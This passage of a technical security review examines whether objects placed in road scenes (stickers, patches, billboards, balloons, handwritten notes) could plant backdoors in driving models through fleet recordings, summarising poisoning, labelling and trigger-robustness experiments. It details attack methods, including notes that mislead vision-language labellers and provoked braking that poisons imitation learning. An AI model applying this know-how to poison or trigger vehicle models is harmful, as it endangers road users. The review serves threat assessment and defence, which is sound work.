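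The model in this test was ResNet50, a common image-recognition network pretrained on 3.31 million photographs of faces. When Dao and colleagues repeated the Naive attack on two other networks, it worked more often on one of them. The table shows the success rates with 10% of the target's images poisoned. In each pair, the person on the left wears the sunglasses, and the attacker wants the model to identify the wearer as the person on the right. A dash means the results for that network don't include the pair.

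| Pair of people | ResNet50 | VGG16 | Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 81.5% | 63.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 and 6 | – | 98.6% | 61.4% |
| 5 and 1 | – | 42.0% | 4.3% |
| 7 and 3 | – | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 6 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 and 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 and 0 | 0% | – | – |
| 4 and 3 | 0% | – | – |

On VGG16, three of the six pairs gave success rates above 40%, so correctly labelled photographs can work, despite the results of the first test. But an attacker would struggle to predict the outcome. The same two people gave a success rate of 81.5% on one network and 5.4% on another, and an attacker who changes only the scene would not normally know which network a developer uses or be able to test the attack first.

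### Why some pairs of people were easier

Dao and colleagues attribute the fifth pair's high success rate to the sunglasses resembling something already in the target's photographs, probably ordinary glasses. To test this, they picked a target who wore black glasses in most photographs and a source who wore nothing on the face. Before they added any photographs of the target in sunglasses, ResNet50 identified 26.21% of the pictures of the source in sunglasses as the target. Adding 12 such photographs of the target, 5% of the target's images, raised this to as much as 75.21%.

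The model had already learned from the target's ordinary, correctly labeled photographs to associate dark frames around the eyes with that person. The sunglasses therefore strengthened an existing association rather than creating a new one.

The researchers then removed the 34 images of the target whose features most resembled those of the source in sunglasses. The success rate fell from 61.54% to 5.98%, but was 69.96% when they instead removed 34 of the target's images at random. This supports their explanation, though less firmly than it first appears, because the 34 may have included the training set's 23 photographs of the target in sunglasses. Even so, at least 11 of the removed images were ordinary photographs, and the final rate was lower than the 26.21% measured before any poisoning, so the ordinary photographs clearly mattered.

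The source's face matters too. An object that hides the features identifying the source during an attack doesn't have to outweigh them. Dao and colleagues found that an unpoisoned model recognised one volunteer, person 3, mainly by the area around the eyes, which sunglasses cover, and another, person 4, mainly by the right cheek, which they don't. Person 3 in sunglasses was much harder for the unpoisoned model to identify, with an average loss of 0.6855 against 0.0038 for person 4. Person 3 was also the source in the pair with the highest Naive success rates on the other two networks.

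This suggests that a sticker covering part of the word "STOP" would be a better trigger than one in an empty corner of the sign. But it would also be more likely to confuse an unpoisoned model and to be noticed by whoever maintains the sign.

All of these results come from only ten volunteers, nine men and one woman, all Asian and between 20 and 25 years old. With so few people, one participant's habit of wearing black glasses could strongly affect the results. The researchers also report that success rates in attacks of this kind can change dramatically between training runs on identical data.

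### Backdoors that activate by accident

Resemblance to the target class may make a backdoor easier to plant, but it also makes the backdoor easier to discover. If a model misidentifies someone in a quarter of their pictures in sunglasses before any attack, ordinary use could reveal the fault. Anyone who notices the fault can also exploit it, so an attacker who finds an object that a model already confuses with the target class may not need to poison the training data.

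Dao and colleagues measured accidental activation in two ways, using models they had poisoned with a stronger attack based on edited images. They first gave the source person objects that resembled the trigger. These lookalikes activated a fake-beard backdoor 50.8% of the time and a sunglasses backdoor only 0.7% of the time. They chose the lookalikes by eye, three for each trigger, so the difference may partly reflect their choices.

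They also put the real trigger on people who were not supposed to activate the backdoor. The model with the sunglasses backdoor identified 13.9% of these pictures as the target. The researchers reduced this to 2.5% by designing the poisoned images so that other people's pictures with the trigger kept their correct names. A scene-only attacker can't tune a backdoor this way. The sticker on the yield signs would affect whatever the model learned to associate with it, possibly including speed-limit signs or advertisements. The attacker would discover these effects only after the cars were using the model.

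### Stronger attacks that need access to the files

Several published clean-label attacks succeed far more often because they change the training images in ways that a person placing stickers in the scene cannot. Headlines about "physical" clean-label backdoors usually refer to these attacks.

One approach is to make the object's natural features less useful, so that the model is more likely to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues slightly altered images of the target class to make them harder for a model to recognise, while a person still saw the right object, and then added the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) leaves the natural features alone and chooses which images of the target class to poison by how hard they are to classify. An attacker could do something roughly similar in the physical world by preferring yield signs that are faded or half hidden by branches. Nobody has shown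 that this would be enough, and *Wicked Oddities* still adds its trigger by editing the images.

The most effective method Dao and colleagues tested was gradient matching. The attacker works out how a model's weights would have to change for it to misidentify the source in sunglasses. The attacker then makes small changes to pictures of the target without sunglasses, so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction. Editing 5% of the target's images, with no colour value changed by more than 16 out of 255, gave success rates of 85.0% to 99.4% on the same five pairs. Real sunglasses with correct labels had failed completely on four of those pairs.

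Even gradient matching worked much less well with a smaller object. The researchers tried to make a model misidentify a cat whenever a tennis ball was in the picture. When they edited 10% of the images in the target class, the attack succeeded 10.3% to 36.3% of the time, depending on the target animal. They suggest that the ball was too minor a feature to outweigh those of the cat.

Zeng and colleagues design the trigger itself to suit the target class. They start with a substitute model $f$, which they train on images they can obtain for themselves, and search for a pattern $\delta$ that makes examples of the target class look even more typical of that class:

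$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{(x,t) \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is a collection of images $x$ from the target class $t$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error, and $\Delta$ is the set of patterns the attacker allows, such as those too faint for people to notice. For a target class of birds, the resulting pattern concentrates features that a model strongly associates with birds. With the same 25 correctly labelled images, this pattern succeeded 97.36% of the time, compared with 2.60% for a plain trigger.

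They also describe a version for the physical world, a small square patch optimised to work in different positions and at different angles. They used software to paste it into 50 training images of bullfrogs, then held a phone displaying the patch in front of a camera. A video shows the model changing its answer to "bullfrog" when the patch appears, while models trained with a white square or random noise as the trigger do not respond to those triggers. The demonstration did not produce a success rate. The video compares three poisoned models, each with its own trigger, so it does not rule out that the optimised patch would also fool a model trained on clean data.

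An attacker could in principle print a patch, unlike a faint change to every pixel, and place it beside real objects before a fleet recorded them. That would make the method a scene-only attack, but in this experiment the physical patch appeared only after training.

*Checkerboard* (2026) requires the attacker to know less than earlier attacks did, since it needs no substitute model and no access to the training data. But the attacker still has to add a fixed pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel, to stored images. A printed checkerboard would not line up with a moving camera's pixels in the same way.

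### What separates the billboards from the sunglasses

Research on accidental spurious correlations helps explain why the two scene-based tests had such different results. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few correctly labelled images in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000. They then counted the test images whose predicted probability of the target label rose by more than 0.1 when the same pattern was present. With a strong noise pattern across the whole image, one to three poisoned samples produced a clear effect.

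This result can be consistent with the failures described above because its measure is much less demanding. If the probability of "yield" for a stop sign rises from 0.01 to 0.15, the sticker counts as having an effect, even though the model still answers "stop". Models evidently learn a cue from correctly labelled examples quite easily, but making that cue strong enough to override the correct evidence is much harder.

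Yang and colleagues found that patterns spread over many pixels generally had more effect than small ones. In their analysis of a simple linear model, even a tiny share of poisoned samples has a sudden and substantial effect when the ratio $\|x_{sp}\|^2/\sigma_{sp}^2$ is large. The numerator measures the strength of the pattern, and the denominator measures how much the same part of the input varies for unrelated reasons. A billboard that fills much of the picture would have a higher ratio than a small sticker on a sign that cars film from many distances and in changing light.

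Size can't be the whole explanation, because sunglasses cover much of a face and still failed for most pairs of people on ResNet50. When Dao and colleagues tested gradient matching with other accessories, a fake beard had a success rate of 97.8% for one pair, compared with 58.5% for a much larger face mask.

The strength of the natural evidence probably mattered more. ResNet50 had been trained on millions of faces before the first poisoned photograph, so it could recognise the target without the sunglasses. A lit lamp is a small part of a street scene, and the simulated network was still adapting to a new city. Traffic signs are more like the faces, because their designers choose shapes and colours that are easy to recognise.

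The billboard animals also gave the model a separate cue for every colour, and they appeared in every training image of an affected light. The model could therefore distinguish all the colours at that light by the animals alone. The sunglasses were a clue to only one of ten people and appeared in at most a tenth of that person's photographs, so the model still had to learn the faces. Once it had learned them, it gained little from the sunglasses.

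Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that natural scenery can act as a cue when it appears with only one class. They used photographs of 60 kinds of object in settings such as autumn, grass, rock and water. In each trial they removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few pictures of just one kind of object in that setting. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures, about 0.02% of the whole set, made the model mistake significantly more of the other objects in that setting for the chosen one. Nobody edited these images, and all the labels were correct. But a significant increase in mistakes is much weaker than a trigger that works on demand, and the effect depended on the setting never appearing with any other kind of object.

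An attacker with an unusual sticker could meet that last condition by putting it only on yield signs. But in most other ways the sticker resembles the sunglasses more than the billboards, because it is small, marks one class, and sits on an object the model can already recognise. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. This evidence suggests that putting stickers on correctly labelled yield signs would most likely shift the model's probabilities slightly without creating a usable backdoor.

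### Tests on real fleets and known incidents

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of security and related problems in self-driving cars, reports no known incidents of poisoning, although it lists several attacks that researchers have devised. A limited literature search in 2026 also found no confirmed incident, and no end-to-end test in which researchers place an object in public, let a working fleet record it, and show that a model trained on the recordings has learned to treat it as a trigger. The search did not include a systematic check of news reports, so it may have missed incidents since the review.

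The absence of reported incidents is also weaker evidence here than for many other kinds of attack, because a backdoor that nobody has activated causes no accident to investigate. If a car did misread a sign with a sticker on it, investigators would probably first suspect an adversarial sticker or a simple recognition error. They would need access to the developer's training data to identify poisoning as the cause.

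## Can the fleet's own labelling attach the wrong label to a placed object?

A fleet's labelling can attach the wrong label to a placed object, but an attacker needs it to repeat the same mistake on most recordings of that object. There is little evidence that an outsider could arrange this from the roadside. Annotators rarely choose the wrong class, and auto-labelling software usually processes many views of an object before labelling it. Models that learn from recorded driving are a more promising target, because anyone who makes a driver brake influences what the model learns.

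If the same mistake did recur, a scene-only attacker would have the advantage of a dirty-label attack without touching the data.

### How often annotators choose the wrong class

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors in four public datasets by relabelling them. Annotators marked every object they could find, and at least 11 people then classified each one. Two of the datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. The table gives the errors in their original labels as a percentage of the objects originally labelled. "Large, clear objects" are at least 40 pixels high, and their new label has a probability of at least 80%.

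| Dataset | Objects counted | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | All | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI | Large, clear objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | All | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | Large, clear objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% is high partly because it includes areas that KITTI's creators deliberately left unlabelled. The classes in both datasets are types of vehicle and person, so error rates for traffic signs could differ.

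Random mistakes at these rates would not help an attacker. Suppose a share $q$ of the stop signs with a certain sticker have the label "speed limit", and the rest have the label "stop". If the model gives "speed limit" a probability of $p$ for such signs, its average cross-entropy loss on them is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. A model that fits these examples well will therefore answer "speed limit" only if more than half of them have that label. At KITTI's higher rate of 2.6%, 200 recordings of the sticker would produce about five wrong labels, and even those five might name different classes. The other 195 would teach the model to read the sign correctly despite the sticker.

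A low average error rate doesn't rule out a consistent mistake about one unusual object. If a dataset of 100,000 images contained 100 with the sticker, and annotators mislabelled all 100, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Missing labels are much more common than wrong ones, and could help an attacker who wants a detector to miss a sign. A detector normally treats an unlabelled area as background, so if annotators kept overlooking signs with the attacker's sticker, it could learn to ignore them. But Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators mostly missed objects that were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and a camera would barely capture a sticker on such a sign.

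### Repeated mistakes and unclear rules

Labelling mistakes are sometimes consistent. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes that work on automated driving for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. One expert, from an annotation company, described subsets of data, such as red cars, that were "systematically mislabeled". Another had used a list of categories from the United States that did not include trams. Annotators using such a list would have to leave out every tram or put it in the wrong category.

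Sensors can also cause repeated errors. A laser scanner records different parts of a scene at slightly different moments, so a fast-moving object appears in several positions. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that this misplaced boxes by up to 2.5 metres in widely used public datasets, where nobody had previously reported the problem. A systematic error can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, although a sticker on a stationary sign would not cause this one.

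The people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed described 140-page guidelines and uncertainty about whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. Unclear instructions like these would help an attacker less than a clear rule that doesn't suit the placed object. Annotators who interpret a vague rule differently produce mixed labels, and the attacker needs them to agree on the same wrong label.

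Printed and altered signs could expose such a rule. Annotators told to label every visible stop sign might include one in an advertisement. If someone used tape to change a 30 km/h limit to 80, annotators told to record the displayed number would write "80". In both examples the label matches what the object looks like, so a model might make the same mistake without any poisoning, and the attacker could simply use the altered sign. A limited search found no measurements of how annotators handle such cases.

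Reviewers may not catch a repeated mistake. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that manually reviewing so much data is not economical, and that annotators trusted automatic labels too readily. Penquitt and colleagues tested this tendency by comparing people's answers with and without a suggested class. The suggestion clearly influenced answers for some everyday objects, but had little or no effect on answers for KITTI's street scenes.

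### What auto-labelling software can see

Software that labels a car's recordings after the drive can use what the car saw both before and after a given moment, while the car itself has to interpret the road in real time. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system from Waymo. It labels recordings from lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces.

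A detector first finds objects in each frame, using that frame and several neighbouring ones. Tracking software then links detections of the same object across the recording, which typically lasts 20 seconds and contains about 200 frames. The system collects all the laser measurements of each object and classifies the object as moving or stationary. For a stationary object, it combines the measurements and produces a single box for the whole recording. On the segments Qi and colleagues tested, these labels were about as accurate as those from human annotators.

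This system locates vehicles and pedestrians and doesn't classify signs. Lidar mainly measures shape and position, so a developer would also need camera images to identify what a sign says. But software could apply the same method to signs by combining its readings from every frame in which a sign appears.

Taking a majority vote across frames strengthens a trigger that works in more than half of them and weakens one that works in less than half. Suppose the software gives all 21 frames of an object the label that wins the vote, and a sticker fools it in 30% of frames, independently each time. The vote would be wrong about 3% of the time. If the sticker worked in 70% of frames, the vote would be wrong about 97% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike and their errors tend to occur together, so the real effect of voting would be less extreme.

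If the developer's map lists a stop sign at the junction, software can flag a label that contradicts the map. The sign's octagonal shape is another clue, since several sensors can detect it and a printed sticker doesn't change it.

In an experiment with a real automated vehicle, *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) used printed patches to attack the software that recognises traffic lights. Fooling the complete system was much harder than fooling a single neural network, because the attack had to produce the same wrong answer over multiple frames. The attack succeeded in some drives, especially at long range, but weakened or failed as the car approached. An offline labeller would also have those close views and could use them to correct its earlier readings.

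### Objects that mislead vision-language models

Some developers now use vision-language models to label driving footage. According to Voxel51, a company that sells data tools, Porsche's pipeline for generating synthetic driving scenes labels the original recordings with one of two such models. These models can read text in images, so words on a placed object could lead them to label it wrongly.

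*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,162 photographs of objects beside a handwritten sticky note. Each note named a different thing, such as "taxi" next to a clock, and some used traffic terms such as "no left turn". The researchers asked each model to choose between the object and the word on the note. For comparison, they covered the writing digitally and asked again.

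The notes reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models that match images with text. Among models that can answer questions, accuracy fell from 98.09% to 39.50% for one small version of LLaVA, from 99.31% to 91.13% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 99.48% to 96.82% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced these. Within several model families, the larger versions were harder to mislead.

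The test probably favoured an attacker more than real labelling would. Each model chose between only two answers, one of them wrong, and saw a single photograph rather than a whole recording. In real labelling, a reviewer could also read the note. A brief search found no experiment in which a physical object misled software that labels driving data, though one may exist.

If such an attack worked, it could fool the labelling model and also plant a backdoor in a small model in the car that is trained on those labels. The small model may be unable to read, so a handwritten note would normally have no effect on it. But if the larger model gave the same wrong label to most images containing the note, the small model could learn to associate the note's appearance with that label.

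### How labelling errors reach the trained model

Companies already routinely use large models to train smaller ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes transferring knowledge from large "teacher" models to smaller "student" models. PlusAI (2026), an automated-driving developer, advertises a pipeline that turns recorded driving into "machine-generated ground truth".

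Some evidence suggests that a student model can inherit its teacher's labelling patterns. *DetZero* (2023) describes an offline labeller that labelled fewer pedestrians than humans did, particularly far from the car. A student trained on its labels produced fewer false detections than one trained on human labels, which the researchers attributed to the missing pedestrians. This pattern was accidental and affected a broad group of objects, so it is only indirect evidence about a planted trigger.

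Developers can reduce the effect of wrong automatic labels. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) adapts co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each helps select reliable labels for the other. Such methods usually favour labels that a network fits easily. This works well against scattered mistakes, but a consistent mistake about a distinctive sticker could also be easy to fit and might not be filtered out.

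Experiments on pseudo-labels, which a model assigns to unlabelled images and then trains on, suggest that attackers do better when the label is correct. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tested attacks that add unlabelled images to the training set. The model used its own prediction as a label only if its confidence exceeded a threshold. Attacks that relied on wrong pseudo-labels failed.

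Their successful attack added a faint repeating grid to images that already belonged to the target class. The model labelled these images correctly and then trained on them, which strengthened the link between the grid and the class. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was above 80% in most tests. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 0.2% of the whole set is about 2% of the target class.

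This attack worked much better than plain triggers with correct labels did in the earlier experiments, but it depended on a digital pattern covering the whole image. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that smaller triggers did not survive the heavy distortions that this kind of training applies to images. A sticker on a sign would probably have the same problem because it covers only a small part of a frame.

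### When the driver's reaction is the label

A model that imitates drivers doesn't need anyone to name the objects in a recording. In his slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vincent Vanhoucke of Waymo summarises one use of recorded driving as "remember what the expert did and copy them". In its simplest form, this kind of training minimises

$$\sum_{i}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),a_i\big),$$

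where $o_i$ is what the car recently observed, $a_i$ is what the driver did next, and $\ell$ measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ is from predicting it. Robots that learn from demonstrations take their targets from recorded actions in a similar way.

A scene-only attacker can influence both $o_i$ and $a_i$. Suppose someone hangs a red balloon beside a road and steps towards the traffic whenever a fleet car passes. The recordings show the balloon and the drivers braking, so the balloon predicts braking in the data even though nobody has edited a file.

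However, the person also appears in the recording and explains the braking much better than the placed object does. Correctly labelled yield signs posed a similar problem, because the model could predict the label from the sign's shape without learning the sticker. The attacker would need to provoke a reaction without adding anything to the recording that explains it better than the object.

Timing could help with this. *Alpamayo-R1*, the NVIDIA driving model described earlier, takes two seconds of history as input and predicts the next six. If the person appears three seconds after the balloon comes into view, the history in some possible training examples would end before the person is visible, while the target path would still include the braking. The balloon would then be the only warning in the input. NVIDIA's method of selecting clips would reduce this effect, because it typically chooses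 a frame only half a second before the car changes its behaviour, when the person would normally be in view.

Upload rules might favour the attacker. Recordings from cars that passed the balloon without incident would help train the model to treat it as harmless, but under rules like BMW's or Volkswagen's, those cars would usually send nothing. Cars that braked hard would be more likely to upload their recordings.

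Even so, the attacker could teach only reactions that drivers actually have. A model that learned to brake suddenly beside a harmless object could cause a rear-end collision. Making cars ignore a stop sign would be harder, since the attacker would have to get many drivers to pass one without stopping. Repeatedly provoking emergency braking would also endanger people and attract attention.

### Attacks that use driving manoeuvres as triggers

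Two recent attacks use the movement of nearby vehicles as a trigger, but in both of them the attacker also edits the training data.

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, attack the controllers that turn a planned path into steering, acceleration and braking. These are simple formulas with a few adjustable numbers, which engineers can set using recordings of how a vehicle responds to commands. The attacker makes small changes to a portion of these recordings, after compromising a test vehicle's data logger or an outside data supplier. The changes are chosen to increase

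$$\|G\|_\infty=\sup_{\omega}\,\sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big),$$

which is the most that the controlled vehicle amplifies a disturbance at any frequency $\omega$. Limits on the size of the changes keep the controller stable and the vehicle's normal behaviour close to what the developer expects.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker drives ahead of the victim and repeatedly speeds up and slows down at the frequency with the greatest amplification. In one simulated case, each cycle took about 11 seconds. An ordinary car between them copied the movement, and the victim overreacted and hit that car.

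In the CARLA simulator, the attack always caused a crash when the attacker's maximum acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 m/s². At 3 m/s² or less, it succeeded 33% of the time against one type of controller and 78% against the other. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes with controllers tuned on clean data, so the poisoning caused the crashes.

Burbano and colleagues also triggered a lane-keeping backdoor with patches placed at regular intervals along the road. The backdoored car crossed the lane boundary by up to 62% of its own width, while a car with a clean controller did not cross it. The researchers had chosen a disturbance just strong enough to bring the clean car to the line, so its result was partly due to the test's design. They then installed the backdoored controller on small robot vehicles themselves, and the driving trigger caused collisions in 50% to 100% of trials.

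In *BADControl*, driving and road patches only activate the backdoor. Someone driving near fleet cars as they record could disturb the cars' motion, but could not alter selected values in the recordings, which the attack requires.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model that chooses the car's actions directly. The model learns by offline reinforcement learning, from a fixed set of recorded situations, actions and rewards (scores for how good each action was). In one version of the attack, two cars overtake the victim at the same time, one on each side, and the victim suddenly turns left.

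The researchers first generated the overtaking manoeuvres in the MetaDrive driving simulator and recorded what the victim would observe. They then replaced the victim's recorded action with the dangerous one and changed the reward. Their attacker is a malicious annotator with access to the dataset, rather than someone who can only drive past. They report that the attack was effective against five learning methods.

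The poisoned model also tended to react when only one car overtook, so the researchers added examples of similar manoeuvres in which the victim's action remained correct. On a real road, ordinary overtaking would supply many such examples without the attacker's help. But the attacker would still need a real driver to turn left suddenly whenever two cars passed together.

Models that predict what other road users will do may be easier to influence just by driving. Their training target is the path another vehicle took, so an attacker who controls that vehicle chooses both the unusual manoeuvre and what follows it. The recording and its label would both be accurate. Chen, Feng and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used driving patterns as triggers against a prediction model. However, an attacker with one car would contribute very little of a fleet's data, and the backdoor would mainly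 cause other cars to misjudge vehicles that repeated the manoeuvre.

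## Does a trigger stay recognisable through real cameras, weather and compression?

Large objects such as traffic cones and footballs have activated backdoors in photographs of real scenes, although cones worked less reliably than in edited images. A Post-it-sized sticker covers so few pixels that it would probably work only at close range. Most of this evidence is about activating a backdoor rather than implanting one, because researchers usually train on clean, edited images and degrade only the test images. Fleet training recordings may be more degraded, since software usually compresses them and may mask parts of them before upload.

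### How many pixels a sticker covers

An object's width in the image, $w$, depends on its real width $W$, its distance $Z$ and the camera's focal length in pixels, $f$:

$$w=\frac{fW}{Z},\qquad f=\frac{N}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

Here $N$ is the image width in pixels and $\theta$ is the horizontal field of view. A camera with images 1,920 pixels wide and a 50° field of view has a focal length of about 2,059 pixels, so a 7.6 cm sticky note appears about 16 pixels wide at 10 metres and 5 pixels wide at 30 metres. Halving the resolution halves both widths. The table gives the sizes of the note and larger objects in pixels.

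| Object | At 10 m | At 30 m | At 30 m, with the image shrunk to 640 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky note, 7.6 cm wide | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Traffic cone, 70 cm tall | 144 | 48 | 16 |
| Stop sign, 75 cm wide | 154 | 51 | 17 |
| Billboard, 3 m wide | 618 | 206 | 69 |

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 1.4 seconds to get from 30 metres to 10 metres away. At ten frames per second, it would record about 14 frames in which the note is between 5 and 16 pixels wide.

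Images in two public lane-detection datasets are smaller than in this example, at 1,640 pixels wide in CULane and 1,280 in TuSimple. With the same lens, the note at 10 metres would cover 13 pixels in CULane and 10 in TuSimple. A higher resolution doesn't always put more pixels on the note, because manufacturers may combine it with a wider lens. With a camera 3,840 pixels across and a 120° field of view, the note would cover only 8 pixels at 10 metres.

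Developers also often shrink images before a model processes them. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used four lane detectors whose input sizes ranged from 320×180 to 800×288 pixels. Shrinking the 1,920-pixel-wide image to 320 pixels wide would leave the note less than 3 pixels wide at 10 metres and less than 1 pixel wide at 30 metres. A sign classifier that works on a full-resolution crop of the sign would keep more of the sticker.

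Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tested how trigger size affects a backdoor attack. They used an image generator to add mud patches to road photographs, and trained a detector to report the lanes too far to one side whenever the mud appeared. The attack success rate was 74.19% with a 40×40-pixel patch, just over 50% with 20×20, and 32.15% with 10×10. With the 50° lens, a sticky note in a CULane image would be 10 pixels wide from about 13 metres away.

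The comparison suggests that a small sticker loses much of its effect well before it becomes invisible. It is only a rough comparison, because mud on a road differs from a sticker on a sign, and a model that processes the sign in detail might respond to smaller marks.

### Movement, light and viewing angle

Movement smears an image while the camera is collecting light. For a car driving straight ahead at speed $v$, an object at a sideways distance $X$ from its path leaves a smear of roughly

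$$b\approx\frac{fXv\,t}{Z^2}$$

pixels, where $t$ is the exposure time. Take a sign 3 metres to the side, a speed of 50 km/h and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, which is plausible in poor light. With the same camera, the smear is about 9 pixels at 10 metres and 1 pixel at 30 metres. The note therefore blurs most at the distance where it would otherwise be easiest to recognise. In bright light, with an exposure of 1 millisecond, the smear would be less than 1 pixel at either distance.

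Turning makes distant objects even harder to recognise. If the car turns at 20° per second, a 10-millisecond exposure adds about 7 pixels of smear at any distance, which is more than the note's width at 30 metres. A cone 48 pixels tall would have blurred edges but keep its general shape and colour.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used software to create both its triggers and the blur, rain and other damage to the images. The attacker controls all of the training and plants a backdoor that makes a detector miss people when the trigger, a picture of a face, is placed on their bodies. The table gives attack success rates for an ordinary backdoor and for one whose training included triggers deliberately made hard to recognise.

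| Simulated damage at test time | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained on distorted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.07% | 81.03% |
| Strongest random noise | 48.07% | 66.75% |
| Motion blur, setting 20 | 76.28% | 81.46% |
| Motion blur, setting 50 | 21.19% | 34.06% |
| Heaviest rain | 69.38% | 76.25% |
| Colour saturation reduced to 20% | 25.37% | 45.08% |
| Colour saturation raised to 120% | 15.98% | 37.95% |

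Moderate blur had little effect, but severe blur almost disabled both backdoors. Rain weakened them much less, which the researchers attribute to the drops being spread evenly across the image without covering the trigger's important features. Changes in saturation, which stand in for changes in light, weakened the backdoors far more than rain did. The highest saturation setting also lowered an unpoisoned detector's overall accuracy score from 52.8 to 40.4, so it impaired detection in general as well as the trigger.

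Qian and colleagues also found that the training images must show the trigger at different sizes. With 10% of the labelled objects poisoned, triggers scaled to fit each person succeeded 85.86% of the time, compared with 20.35% for an earlier method that used one fixed size.

Viewing angle mainly affects flat triggers. A sticker turned away from the camera by an angle $\phi$ appears $\cos\phi$ times its full width, so at 60° it looks half as wide. A sign facing along the road, 3 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead, loses only 4% of its apparent width. A traffic cone looks much the same from every side.

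Some triggers lose more of their effectiveness at night than others. Liao and colleagues tested their backdoors on CULane images taken in different light, using software to add the mud or cone. With mud, the success rate was 5 to 7 percentage points lower at night than in normal conditions, and with cones it was 2 to 4 points lower, depending on the detector. On a real sign, an ordinary paper sticker that looks bright by day might look like a dark patch at night, because the sign around it reflects headlights back towards the car.

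*MOBA* (2025) points out that lidar triggers designed on a computer often don't account for how strongly a material reflects the laser or the angle of its surface, so they perform much worse when built. Its method starts from the reflectance of real materials, and the paper reports consistently high success on data collected outdoors. A thin paper sticker hardly changes an object's shape, so it would mainly be a trigger for cameras.

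### Damage to recordings and damage at activation

Bad light, blur and rain can affect a trigger both when a fleet car records it for training and when the attacker later shows it to a car running the trained model. Compression and masking affect the trigger only in training if the car applies them just to the recordings it uploads and its driving software uses images directly from the camera. The model may then learn from worse images than those it processes on the road.

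If the damage removes the sticker from the recordings, the model can't learn it, even if the sticker is clearly visible later. If the damage only alters the sticker, the model may learn the altered version and respond less reliably to the original. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when the size of a pattern changed. Their detector responded 87% of the time to a 50-pixel pattern, the size used in training, and less often when they enlarged or shrank it.

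Wenger and colleagues trained their models on unaltered photographs of people wearing bandanas, sunglasses and other objects, and degraded only the test photographs, using blur, JPEG compression and random noise. They increased each kind of damage in steps, with blur filters up to 40 pixels wide on photographs of 224×224 pixels.

The larger triggers, bandanas and sunglasses, still worked when the photographs were damaged enough to reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary faces. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success fell along with accuracy. But even the smaller triggers were on faces photographed at close range, so they probably covered more pixels than a sticker on a distant sign. The results also don't show whether a model could learn a trigger from photographs damaged in the same way.

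JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and tends to discard the finest detail within each block. A 5-pixel sticker can fit inside one block, where its pattern may be reduced to a change of colour. A nearby cone covers many blocks, so its outline should survive. Video compression saves more space by storing many frames as differences from neighbouring frames, which may remove further detail from small, moving objects.

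A limited search found no experiment that trained a model on compressed fleet video of a physical trigger. The closest evidence, which again concerns activation, comes from Wenger and colleagues, whose bandana trigger had a 95% success rate on video filmed with an iPhone 11. Phones normally compress the video they record, so this large trigger, filmed at close range, probably survived ordinary compression.

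Masking faces affects a narrower range of triggers. Software like BMW's, which masks faces before upload, could hide sunglasses and bandanas, two of the best-tested physical triggers. It might also mask the picture of a face that Qian and colleagues printed on a T-shirt as the trigger for their tests with real people.

A model trained on masked recordings might still run on unmasked images in the car. Sunglasses shown by the attacker would then have no effect, even if clearly visible, because the model had never learned the association.

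### Training with simulated distance, angle and light

An attacker who controls training can prepare a backdoor for difficult conditions, as Xue, He and colleagues (2021) did for a face-recognition model in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*. Their main trigger was a 6 cm black square stuck to a person's forehead.

They started with 10,000 training photographs of 100 people and added up to 100 photographs of people with the square, labelled with the target person's name. In each round of training, every poisoned photograph had a 50% chance of being changed by software. Writing $x$ for the face, $\delta$ for the trigger and $T$ for the simulated changes, the model received

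$$p\,T(x+\delta)+(1-p)(x+\delta),$$

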